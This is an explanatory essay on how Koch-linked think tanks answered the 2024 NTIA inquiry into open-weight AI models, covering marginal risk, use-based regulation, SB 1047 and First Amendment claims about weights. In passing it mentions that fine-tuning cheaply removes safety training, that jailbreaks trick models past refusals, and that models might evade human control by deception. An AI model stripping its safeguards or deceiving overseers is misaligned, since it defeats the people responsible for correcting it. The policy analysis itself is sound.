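# Koch-network think tanks on open-weight AI models and the 2024 NTIA inquiry

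## What did the NTIA ask in 2024, and which Koch-funded groups answered?

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. On 26 February 2024 it opened a public inquiry into open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and modify. President Biden had asked for advice on the models' risks and benefits and on what, if anything, the government should do about them, including whether to restrict their release. The agency received 332 written comments, and in July 2024 it recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict release for the time being.

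Several free-market groups had urged the NTIA not to restrict open-weight models. Some of them belong to the Koch network, meaning the organisations that the industrialist Charles Koch founded or that he and his philanthropies, including the Charles Koch Foundation and Stand Together Trust, substantially fund. At least four of the seven groups relevant here filed comments: the Abundance Institute, the R Street Institute, the Reason Foundation and the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE). The other three, Americans for Prosperity (AFP), the Cato Institute and the Mercatus Center, have the clearest links to Koch, but searches turn up no filing by Cato or Mercatus, and it is unclear whether AFP filed.

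### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output for a given input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Users send text through an app or a programming interface, and the company runs the model on its own computers and sends back the answer. Because every request passes through its machines, the company can filter requests, ban a customer or withdraw the model.

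NTIA's July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, lists modification first among the consequences of releasing weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on a smaller set of examples, with far less money and skill than it takes to train a new one. A hospital might do this with medical text. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. NTIA cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, without loss of performance. Users can get around the safeguards of closed models too, with "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse. But the company behind a closed model can watch for jailbreaks and respond, which does not work reliably once the weights are out.

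The developer also can no longer recall the model. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who already have the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

The developer also can no longer see what users do. OpenAI told the agency that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were misusing its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. This lack of visibility also benefits a bank or clinic that does not want to share its data with an AI company. In practice, use is not completely hidden, because the largest models usually run in commercial data centres, where legal orders can be enforced.

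The Reason Foundation's filing, *Comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (Gulker, Purnell and Sill, 2024), misdescribes model weights. It calls them numbers "assigned to the data" when the model produces output, and gives a hypothetical in which researchers put different weights on different parts of the academic literature. But no single number in a finished model represents a source such as medical journals, and a researcher who wants the model to rely more on those journals has to fine-tune it.

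### Degrees of openness, and marginal risk

Developers have many options between a closed app and a free download. They can give the weights only to vetted researchers, release a model in stages and check for problems at each stage, or publish the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, though such terms are hard to enforce. Chilson and Whitehair (2024) of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, contrast two licences in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*. Meta's Llama licence prohibits uses such as spam, while the standard Apache 2.0 licence on Mistral's models restricts no uses. A developer can also publish the weights but keep the training data and code private.

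Everyone in the inquiry also needed the idea of marginal risk. The comment by researchers at Stanford and Princeton defines it as the extent to which open models increase risk relative to closed models or existing technologies such as search engines (Stanford HAI, 2024). For disinformation, the marginal risk depends on how much easier an open-weight image generator makes the work of a propagandist who already has Photoshop and closed generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

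In its report, the NTIA made the test stricter by adding a third comparison. Suppose a new open-weight model can help someone write malicious software. The analyst first sets aside the help a closed model would give equally well, then the help a search engine or smaller AI model would give, and finally what people can already do with earlier open-weight models, because no new rule can recall those. Only what remains counts as marginal risk when deciding on restrictions.

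The logic is sound for a regulator who wants to know what a restriction would achieve, but each release raises the baseline against which the next one is judged. A series of models could each add little danger while the total grows substantially. The NTIA guarded against the simplest version of this mistake by noting that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

The second difficulty is that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release. Missing evidence favours release if the government must show marginal risk before restricting anything, but it favours holding back if the developer must show safety first.

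Commenters with different views on open models accepted the concept of marginal risk. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted open models left alone, while the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was worried about biological design tools. Both Meta and Johns Hopkins asked the NTIA to consider marginal risk, and the agency found that commenters generally agreed it was the right framework.

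### The executive order and the request for comment

Biden signed his executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI on 30 October 2023. In section 4.6, he directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, to seek public input on "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are widely available and to report to him with recommendations.

The term has a technical definition. A dual-use foundation model is one trained on broad data, generally without human labelling of each example, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

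- helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws;
- evading human control by deception.

A model with built-in safeguards still falls under the definition, which makes sense given how cheaply a user can take them out.

NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, contained nine numbered questions, most with several parts. The agency first asked what should count as "open" or "widely available", and how long an open-weight model usually takes to match a given closed one. It then asked about the risks of publishing weights compared with keeping them private, and about the benefits for competition, research, safety and national security. Other questions covered technical safeguards, the lessons of open-source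 software, and whether anyone can regain control of weights that have already spread.

The NTIA came closest to asking about a ban in question 7. It asked which legal or security measures could reliably prevent wide access to a model's weights, what part the government should play in "supporting or restricting" their availability, and whether hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub should carry models that fall short of safety standards. In question 8, it asked whether computing power was a useful long-term threshold for regulation. The order had set one at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

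The NTIA could only advise, and it did not propose a rule or offer a draft restriction for comment. Commenters who opposed licensing or export controls were arguing against measures the government might adopt later.

Comments were due by 27 March 2024 (NTIA, 2024). On 5 April, NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332. The Open Source Initiative's round-up, *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, gives the number as 362. NTIA repeated its own figure in its July report, so 332 is the safer number.

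### What ties the seven groups to Koch

Charles Koch and his late brother David built an industrial group with refineries, pipelines and petrochemical plants. The seven groups have different kinds of links to Charles Koch, and the evidence is better for some links than for others.

Charles Koch's role as a founder is clearest at AFP and Cato. According to DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*, Koch created AFP and bankrolls it. DeSmog is a news site that investigates the fossil fuel industry and is critical of the network. AFP is more a campaigning organisation than a think tank, and it spent more than $157 million on the 2024 elections. Koch also co-founded Cato, a libertarian think tank in Washington, in the 1970s. Founding a group decades ago does not establish that he paid for its work on AI in 2024.

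DeSmog reports that Mercatus, a research centre at George Mason University, has received "millions of dollars" from the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation, but it doesn't give an exact sum or any years. Mercatus can therefore be called Koch-funded, though it is unclear how much of its budget the money covered or whether any of it arrived while the NTIA was taking comments.

It is harder to tell whether the four groups that filed are Koch-funded. David Koch was a trustee of the Reason Foundation for many years, but that personal tie does not show the size of any grant. Abundance, R Street and ICLE described themselves to the agency in ways that neither establish nor rule out a Koch grant. American charities generally do not have to name their donors publicly, but grant-making foundations must list their recipients and the amounts in public annual tax returns. A dated entry in one of those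 returns would settle the question for each group. Without one, it is unproven whether Abundance, R Street and ICLE are Koch-funded or independent of Koch.

The filings also do little to declare independence from donors. Thierer (2024), in *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments*, calls R Street "nonprofit, nonpartisan", which describes its tax status and party politics. The Abundance filing carries a notice that the views are the authors' and not necessarily the institute's. Chilson and Whitehair write about independence from AI companies rather than donors. The institute builds its own tools on Mixtral, and they say open models keep it from relying too heavily on a company whose policy positions it may oppose.

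### Who filed

Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, filed first, on 20 March. Reason Foundation filed on 26 March and later published a version on its website as *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024). Abundance's comment and an 18-page submission by Kristian Stout, ICLE's director of innovation policy, arrived on the last day, 27 March. All four opposed singling out open-weight models for restriction, and Stout (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, argued just as firmly that the government should not favour open models over closed ones.

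| Group | Koch tie | Filing in the NTIA inquiry | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Prosperity | Koch created and funds it | Not established | – |
| Cato Institute | Charles Koch co-founded it | None found | – |
| Mercatus Center | "Millions" in grants; years and exact sums not given | None found | – |
| Reason Foundation | David Koch was a trustee; grants not established | 26 March 2024 | Gulker and colleagues |
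| Abundance Institute | Not established | 27 March 2024 | Chilson and Whitehair |
| R Street Institute | Not established | 20 March 2024; also signed a coalition letter | Thierer |
| ICLE | Not established | 27 March 2024 | Stout |

Searches found no comment from Mercatus or Cato, though one could still exist in the docket (number NTIA-2023-0009 on Regulations.gov). The Open Source Initiative's round-up lists neither group, but it is a selection that includes R Street and ICLE and omits Abundance and Reason, both of which certainly filed. The notes to the NTIA's July report are also an incomplete record of who filed. In its discussion of competition, the NTIA cites the Abundance comment for the point that shared weights spare newcomers the cost of training a model, but in nearly 180 notes on concepts, risks and benefits it cites no comment by Reason, ICLE or R Street. Still, Mercatus and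 Cato publish their work widely, so a formal comment that no search brings up would be unusual.

AFP analysts Faith Burns and James Czerniawski sent the federal government comments on AI, which DeSmog describes, but they wrote them in March 2025, to a different office, about the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In the Reason filing, Gulker and colleagues quote a comment to the NTIA that also predates the 2024 inquiry. Neil Chilson and Will Rinehart wrote it in June 2023 for the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, in response to an earlier inquiry on AI accountability.

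On 25 March 2024 R Street also joined 22 other organisations and 24 academics in a letter to the Secretary of Commerce, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), which the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla drafted. The signers asked for policy based on "clear evidence of marginal risks" and warned against broad export controls on weights. None of the other six groups signed, though Chilson and Whitehair told the agency that they fully agreed with the letter on the benefits of open models. The NTIA cites the letter several times. R Street's co-signers included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Knowledge, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Accountable Tech, so a group's opposition to broad restrictions on weights is poor evidence that Koch money influenced it.

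## Why did these groups want to regulate uses of AI rather than the release of models?

The four groups that filed with the NTIA wanted the law to deal with people who do harm with AI and to leave developers free to publish their models. They reasoned that a model does nothing until someone uses it, and that the same model can write a cover letter or a phishing email. Chilson and Whitehair, writing for the Abundance Institute, made the fullest case. R Street, Reason and ICLE reached similar conclusions but differed over how much additional regulation to accept.

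### The Abundance Institute's argument

Chilson and Whitehair begin by arguing that openness is a gradient. They count even a chat window as partly open, because ChatGPT gave millions of people access to a model they could not have run themselves. They expect dozens if not hundreds of variations in openness, so they think a legal line between open and closed would usually be arbitrary.

The law can still draw a line on a gradient of openness, as it does with speed limits and drinking ages, and the line makes sense if something important changes near it. Releasing weights is such a change because the developer cannot withdraw them once strangers hold a copy. Chilson and Whitehair supply a workable definition of an open model as one whose weights the developer has posted in at least one freely accessible repository. They offer it only as a description and want it to have little legal effect.

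These groups argue that every risk the NTIA listed, and every benefit, would come from somebody's use of a model. An agency that writes rules for the model itself has to foresee those uses, and nobody can list them all for a general-purpose tool. They call this a "knowledge problem". They say that before an agency steps in, it should ask whether it can learn enough to do better than the market, which gathers information through prices, reputation and customer feedback. It is most likely to do better when it regulates a particular use, because the harm and the possible remedies are easiest to see there.

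These groups prefer ex post enforcement, which punishes or compensates harm after it occurs, because technology changes quickly while the harms that law deals with, such as injury, fraud and discrimination, change slowly. Someone judging a past case also has facts that a rule-writer lacked. Much of the law needed for this approach already exists. For example, a lender that uses a model to discriminate against racial minorities is breaking current law, whether the model is open or closed.

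Chilson and Whitehair compare regulating AI to regulating electricity. Tort law, licences for electricians, consumer protection, product recalls and industry standards govern how people use electric power. Separate rules for power stations and transmission lines address the dangers and economics of producing and moving it. Nobody restricts power generation to prevent house fires caused by botched repairs or to stop television broadcasts of lies. By the same reasoning, they argue, rules for AI developers should cover only the direct risks of developing a model. Those rules could be light, since training a model is physically safer than running a power station.

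The electricity analogy fits closed models better than open ones. A utility can disconnect a customer, much as OpenAI can ban an account, but nobody can cut off a person who has downloaded a model's weights. Product recalls don't work on downloaded weights either. Electricians also need a licence before they work on wiring, which is a rule that applies before any harm occurs. The analogy supports regulating uses, but it does not support waiting until harm has occurred.

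Chilson and Whitehair also argue that open-weight models save money. The low price of Mixtral 8x7B let the Abundance Institute run far more experiments per donor dollar while building its own tools. They expect open weights to turn models into a commodity. If every firm can get a good model for free, owning one gives no lasting advantage, and profits move to computing power, private data and skill at adapting models.

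The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. To show that open models level the playing field between firms, they cite research in which generative AI helped weaker workers most, but that research was about workers rather than firms, and about AI tools in general rather than open models. The supply of open models also depends on companies choosing to give them away. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington, pointed out that Mistral had already withheld the weights of its newer model, Mistral Large. He thought rising training costs might leave open models further behind.

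### How R Street, Reason and ICLE differed

Thierer, writing for R Street, proposed "technological agnosticism" in place of regulation, meaning that government should favour neither open nor closed systems, because no formula gives the right amount of openness. He also found the NTIA's position awkward, because the agency had asked in 2023 how to make AI systems more transparent and was now asking whether some were too transparent.

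Thierer relied for safety on standards that companies follow voluntarily and engineers revise as they learn, such as the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He also endorsed a list of good practices for open-source projects, which included taking a stand against unethical uses and considering technical restrictions. Technical restrictions do little for open weights, because users can remove them. He had a better argument against mandatory rules, which was that a hobbyist working from a dorm room cannot get through a licensing process designed for a large company.

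Gulker and colleagues at Reason put more trust in markets, and they asked only that the NTIA not recommend restrictions "at this time". They compare AI with music downloads. Companies assumed people would want to own files, but customers preferred streaming, which few had foreseen. They argue that government should step in only when it observes a clear market failure.

Gulker and colleagues claim more than the evidence supports. They write that openness brings benefits "without any evidence of specific risks" beyond those of closed models. The researchers they quote had said only that current research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk and that more was needed. Gulker and colleagues also told the NTIA that no fully operational open model with third-party applications existed yet, but a day later the Abundance Institute described the applications it was building on Mixtral.

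Stout, writing for ICLE, defended closed models most warmly and also accepted the most regulation. He noted that consumers mostly choose Windows or macOS over Linux, while many software developers prefer Linux, so neither open nor closed development is better for everyone. He would leave search engines and chatbots to baseline guidelines, but he wanted impact assessments, ethical reviews and continuing monitoring for high-risk uses such as policing and the military. He also proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a system under a regulator's supervision before wider release. These proposals would regulate uses ex ante, before harm occurs, which Chilson and Whitehair hardly consider.

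An open-weight model has no fixed place in that scheme because the same file can run a homework tutor or a police database. The review therefore has to happen wherever someone deploys the model, and it will miss criminals because they will not apply for it.

Stout's argument that companies have every reason to fix bad behaviour has a similar problem. His example is Google's Gemini, which produced historically false pictures in early 2024, including ethnically diverse US senators from the 1800s. Google turned the feature off while it worked on a repair, which it could do because Gemini ran on its own computers. A developer can't turn off copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

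### Ostrowski on who should pay

In May 2024, after the comment period had closed, the Abundance Institute published *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software*, a primer by James Ostrowski, a law student. It separates rules on development, such as licences and audits before release, from rules on deployment, which apply to whoever puts the model to use. If a non-profit publishes a vision model and a company builds it into a self-driving car, the car company should be responsible for a crash.

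Ostrowski's main objection to development rules is that large companies can afford them and open projects can't. Microsoft had proposed that AI providers verify their customers' identities, but someone who posts weights for anyone to download doesn't know who the users are and has no money for a legal defence. Ostrowski notes that Microsoft and OpenAI both favoured licensing, and he suspects them of wanting to raise their rivals' costs. He may be right, but a rule that benefits Microsoft could still prevent harm.

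Ostrowski gives the other side a fairer hearing than the filings do. He takes up the tort principle of the "cheapest cost avoider", which places liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Developers know their models best, so the principle might point to them. He tests it on deepfakes, with a criminal who imitates someone in order to steal money:

- If the criminal fools a bank, the bank should bear the cost. It already checks identities, and it only has to decide whether the caller is its customer. A company selling deepfake software would have to judge whether each clip might deceive somebody, somewhere.
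- If the criminal fools the person's family, a commercial deepfake service is better placed than the family to prevent the fraud. It can check its customers and screen what they make. Ostrowski admits that the victims will have trouble finding the culprit.

He then adds that the service may be running someone else's open model, whose developer cannot easily do such checks. If the criminal instead runs the open model at home, no intermediary can be held liable, and the principle leaves a choice between the family and the developer at the moment of release. Ostrowski does not work through that case, but he concedes that a government can monitor the computing power of a few big developers more easily than every harm that later results.

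### Mercatus, Cato and California's SB 1047

The dispute became a practical one in 2024, when California considered SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of very large models to test them and certify that they were unlikely to cause major harm. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes critics' fears that the added liability would discourage companies like Meta from releasing weights, and that start-ups unable to train their own models would suffer most.

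The clearest link to Mercatus is Dean Ball, whom the legal affairs site Lawfare introduced on its podcast as a research fellow there. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball objected that the California bill covered any model that performed as well as the largest ones, however little computing power went into it. He argued that rules aimed at the largest companies would also apply to start-ups, because open-source developers compete on efficiency and a small open model was matching GPT-3.5 almost every week. The article gives Ball's own view, and he may not yet have joined Mercatus when he wrote it.

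Ball later helped draft a federal bill to override state laws of this kind. One of his co-writers presented it in *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, published in From the New World. Yet Ball's position was not purely use-based. On the Lawfare podcast, he called SB 1047's transparency about safety plans a good idea for the industry. Limited searches found no 2024 article by a Cato scholar on open models or SB 1047, though one may well exist.

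A writer in Reason, the Reason Foundation's magazine, argued more bluntly that the bill would make developers liable for other people's harmful modifications without telling them which safeguards would be enough, so they would keep their models closed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener replied that he had already made concessions to the open-source community by setting a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and limiting key requirements to models "controlled by the developer".

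The bill was vetoed. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), agree with the critics about its practical effect. They write that the most advanced open-weight models could not have met the duties it imposed after release, because a developer cannot patch the copies in circulation or stop people from misusing them. Supporters of such bills worry about the same lack of control.

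### Does the record of open-source software carry over?

Chilson and Whitehair wanted the NTIA to start from the history of open-source software, whose benefits, they say, have far exceeded its risks. They cite a review of 1,607 codebases, 96% of which contained open-source code. The coalition letter that R Street signed, in the copy hosted by the Open Source Initiative, has the same percentage but 1,067 codebases. Both cite Synopsys' *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2024), where the number is 1,067, so the Abundance filing appears to have swapped two digits. Ostrowski's "more than 1,700" is from the previous year's edition.

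The 96% figure is accurate for the sample. Synopsys sells code audits, and it drew the sample from its customers' codebases, mostly ones it had checked before a merger or acquisition. The coalition letter overstates the result by applying it to all commercial software.

In the same audits, Synopsys assessed 936 of the codebases for security risks and found at least one known open-source vulnerability in 84% of them and a high-risk one in 74%. Chilson and Whitehair claim that the advantages of open source "overwhelmingly outweigh" the disadvantages. That may be true, but wide use shows only that firms find open source valuable.

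The figure of more than $8 trillion comes from a working paper by researchers at Harvard Business School and the University of Toronto. The Stack, a technology news site, reports their estimate as up to $8.8 trillion in value to users, so the filing and the letter quote it fairly. The researchers counted the lines of code in open-source packages and estimated the labour cost for a firm to rewrite them. The total is so large because they assumed each firm would have to replace the software for itself. They put the supply-side value at $4.15 billion, about 2,000 times less. Neither number subtracts the cost of misuse or measures the value of model weights.

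Ostrowski puts the value of machine learning software in 2022 at $30 billion, citing a conference paper from July of that year. He warns that development rules would "wind back" at least that much, which assumes that no open project would survive them.

A bigger difficulty is that weights can't be corrected line by line as source code can, and this is the difference that matters most for safety. R Street Institute's *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*, which followed the NTIA's July report, describes open-weight models as systems whose "underlying code" people can inspect and modify. With ordinary software, a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and publish a patch. But a weights file contains billions of numbers, and no line in it holds the ability to write malicious software. Withers argues that isolating a specific bug in such a network is impractical,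 and that the fine-tuning developers use to make models refuse harmful requests has largely failed to remove the underlying abilities.

A company running flawed software wants the patch because it is the likely victim of an attack. Even so, a third of the codebases Synopsys assessed for security still contained a version of jQuery, a popular web library, with a flaw its maintainers had already fixed. But someone who wants to use a model for crime has no reason to install a safer version.

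The comparison is stronger for research and cost. Withers grants that public weights let outsiders study how a model's inner workings affect its behaviour, adapt it to their needs and run it without sending data to a third party. Nobel and colleagues, like the Abundance Institute, accept that openness is a matter of degree, but unlike the institute they conclude that rules should be more precise. They want policymakers to weigh the openness of each component, such as data, code and weights, separately. They think treating openness as all or nothing makes a complete ban more likely.

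### The lender and the anonymous attacker

Suppose a bank uses an open-weight model to score loan applications, and the model rejects black applicants with the same finances as white applicants it accepts. A rejected applicant knows which bank refused her and can complain to a regulator, which can demand the bank's records and look for a pattern across thousands of decisions. The bank has money to pay damages and a business to protect. Gulker and colleagues describe this kind of complaint-based enforcement for hiring and other fields. It is slow, since an investigation may start only after enough people complain, but it works equally well for open and closed models.

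Suppose someone downloads the same model, removes its safeguards and uses it to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital does not know who did it, and no AI company has a record of the attacker's requests because he ran the model on his own machine. He may live abroad, and he probably could not pay for the damage anyway.

Penalties deter less when arrest is less likely. If an attacker stands to gain $50,000 and would owe $1 million on conviction, but the police catch only one attacker in a hundred, his expected penalty is $10,000, which is less than his gain. The company behind a closed model could at least ban him before he tries again.

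Closed models don't solve this problem either, and criminals were breaking into hospital computer systems before language models existed. The case for restricting the release of an open model depends on its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already pose.

Thierer comes closest to answering the objection. He acknowledges "significant challenges" in constraining what people do with open models after release, but says policy should still target specific uses and users. He points out that books, magazines and online videos already describe how to build dangerous weapons, and that open systems help people find and fix vulnerabilities. The comparison with books is fair as long as a model adds little to what they already provide.

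Ostrowski proposes making potential targets such as banks defend themselves and passing narrow laws where gaps appear, like New York's law against sharing deepfake pornography without consent. Banks can defend themselves, but most families can't, and even a narrow law can't be enforced without someone to charge. Chilson and Whitehair don't discuss attackers whom nobody can identify. They say that people should answer for their own acts and not for those of others, which is a good reason not to punish a developer for a stranger's crime but doesn't explain how a government could prevent that crime.

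Stout makes the largest concession, calling chemical, biological and nuclear weapons "obvious subjects for regulatory control." He objects mainly to the executive order's vaguer category of models that evade human oversight. He would regulate powerful systems designed for weapons work and leave general chatbots alone. But the order also covered general models that someone could easily modify for such work, and developers can't see those modifications when the weights are open.

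Stout's concession brings him closer than he may have intended to the Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), which called for keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. None of the four groups told the NTIA what a developer should do if its own pre-release tests showed that a model gave real help with a biological weapon. Stout's concession implies that the government could act at that point, but he does not say whether it should use testing, licensing or a ban, or who would decide. Laws that apply only after harm occurs would do little in such a case, because no court could compensate the victims of an epidemic and the attacker might not fear prison.

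## Would a ban on publishing model weights violate the First Amendment?

Chilson and Whitehair told the NTIA that publishing model weights is a form of speech, which the First Amendment protects. If they are right, the government might be unable to ban the release of a model even when it has good reason to fear the model. No court appears to have ruled on weights. The older cases about computer code support the argument less than the Abundance filing suggests, and a narrow restriction on models with proven dangerous abilities would probably survive a challenge.

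The NTIA had not asked about the First Amendment. Chilson and Whitehair raised it themselves, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Courts have treated source code, the text that programmers write, as protected expression.
2. In the 1996 Bernstein case, a federal court in California said the same of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes.
3. Weights are like object code, because they convey information to the computer that runs the model.
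4. People who want to publish weights therefore have a speech interest that the First Amendment protects.

They add, quoting the same court, that recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are speech even though they are purely functional. They also see speech interests for sites that host weights, companies that run models for others, app developers and end users.

A court could accept their conclusion and still uphold a ban. It would have to weigh the speech interest against the government's reasons, and the result would depend on how demanding a test it applied.

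### What the courts decided about encryption code

In the early 1990s the US government classed encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him share either the source code or the paper describing it, and he sued (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

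The first ruling came on 15 April 1996 in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, when Judge Marilyn Patel of the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case and found that source code was speech. According to a summary by Internet Library, she concluded that Bernstein had a "colorable" constitutional challenge, meaning one plausible enough to go forward. She had not yet decided whether the export rules were unconstitutional, but Bernstein later won on that point in her court.

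The support for the second premise comes from this early ruling. Judge Patel compared code to a player piano roll, which the law protects as music even though it makes the instrument play without anyone reading it. She thought object code was protected too. But Bernstein was asking to publish source code, so her remarks about object code went further than the case required.

In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and it expressly declined to rule on object code. According to Internet Library, Judge Bright, who was in the majority, saw merit in the dissenter's view that source code is often just a tool for operating computers, and he suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

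On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, which then had no legal force. The larger group never ruled because, according to Rozenshtein, the State Department settled and let Bernstein post his code.

Chilson and Whitehair cite the 1996 ruling, which the Ninth Circuit's order did not withdraw. But a trial judge's opinion binds no other court, and the appeals judges who later heard the case avoided the point about object code that the argument depends on.

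The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent for the first premise. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption source code on his course website, and the export rules treated posting online as an export. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

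Junger did not win the right to post his code, however. The government had just amended its rules, so the appeals court reversed the ruling against him and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new rules. It also said that national security interests can outweigh protected speech, but found that the record did not settle whether they did in his case.

The Abundance filing also oversimplifies how the dispute ended. Chilson and Whitehair correctly write that lawsuits and the spread of strong encryption abroad led President Clinton to take commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. But as the Sixth Circuit explained, the change moved control from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which still required export licences for most encryption software in electronic form.

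### Can a file that nobody reads be speech?

On 4 April 2024, eight days after the comment deadline, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published his reply to the coalition letter that R Street had signed. The letter was more careful than the Abundance filing, warning that courts "may find" that export controls on weights implicate the First Amendment.

He thinks the comparison with source code fails because people use source code to explain ideas, while weights mainly control what a machine does. Someone with basic Python can follow the source code of a small model, but even a skilled engineer can't tell what its weights mean by looking at them. He also borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr to show that conveying information is not enough to make something speech. Handing someone a new padlock to take apart may be the best way to explain it, but that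 doesn't make the padlock speech. If conveying information were enough, robbing a bank to teach someone how to do it would also be protected.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written in 2024 by legal commentators who disagreed about the merits of California's SB 1047, adds that no human writes the weights either, since training produces them. This is the strongest point against comparing weights to object code. Rozenshtein reports that Judge Patel protected object code because it still contains the text of the source program. A piano roll likewise carries music that somebody composed, but a weights file doesn't contain a programmer's text in that sense.

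The best reply is based on the expression that goes into language models. An article in Lawfare argues that they are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech", though it describes the point as contestable. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) compares the developer's choices of training data, objectives and guardrails to the editorial control that the Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice*. But he is defending the words and pictures a model produces. A court could protect those and still treat the model's weights as part of a machine rather than as speech.

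Scientific data poses a harder problem for Rozenshtein. Raw seismograph readings are about as unreadable as weights, yet the First Amendment may well protect publishing those readings. He answers that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world. That is fair for a company releasing a product, but some researchers study weights to learn how models work. A scientist who published a small model for colleagues to examine would have a better claim than the company, similar to Junger's.

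Rozenshtein also allows for an exception if a restriction kept people from using models at all. That might violate the users' rights, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. He doubts that this exception would do much to protect open weights, since most people use models that run in the cloud. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on the legal risks of licensing AI models, also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects model algorithms but not weights.

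### What a ban would have to survive

If weights are speech, whether a ban is constitutional depends mostly on the level of scrutiny courts apply. Courts apply strict scrutiny when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail this test. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny when a law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its message. Such a law must further an important or substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not burden speech much more than that interest requires.

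In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit considered source code for a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. The court agreed that the First Amendment applied to the code but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Model weights are harder to read than that source code, so they would be unlikely to get stronger protection.

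The Lawfare commentators expected SB 1047 to pass intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court has accepted interests as ordinary as preventing petty crime, and preventing mass casualties is plainly weightier. The bill would also have restricted open release only where a developer could not certify that its model was reasonably safe. The commentators thought a regulator would lose in court if it rejected certifications without reading them or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet.

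Still, the government can't win just by citing national security. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit repeated the Supreme Court's requirement that the government show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will reduce them directly and materially. Evidence of marginal risk would therefore matter in court as well as in policymaking.

A ban on publishing a model's weights would have a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge if tests before release showed that the model gave novices substantial help in making a pathogen, beyond what they could get elsewhere. A ban on every open model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be harder to defend, because computing power is a rough guide to danger and the rule would catch harmless models. The government would also have to explain what either ban achieved if a foreign developer had already published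 equally capable weights.

### Rules about how a model answers

Chilson and Whitehair also argue that strict scrutiny should apply to any requirement that developers train models before release to answer prompts in "government-preferred ways". This argument is stronger when the preference is political. Even the Lawfare commentators, who reject most First Amendment objections to safety laws, agree that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

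The word "any" makes the claim too broad, though. A rule requiring a model to refuse to explain how to build a biological weapon also favors one answer over another. The commentators would apply intermediate scrutiny to such a rule because they do not regard most AI output as human expression. They add that courts have long allowed limits on speech integral to a crime. Barthold would dispute their starting point, because he holds that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source.

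This dispute matters as much for closed models as for open ones. The same objection would apply if a government dictated the political opinions in ChatGPT's answers, even if it didn't restrict any weights.

### The debate in 2026

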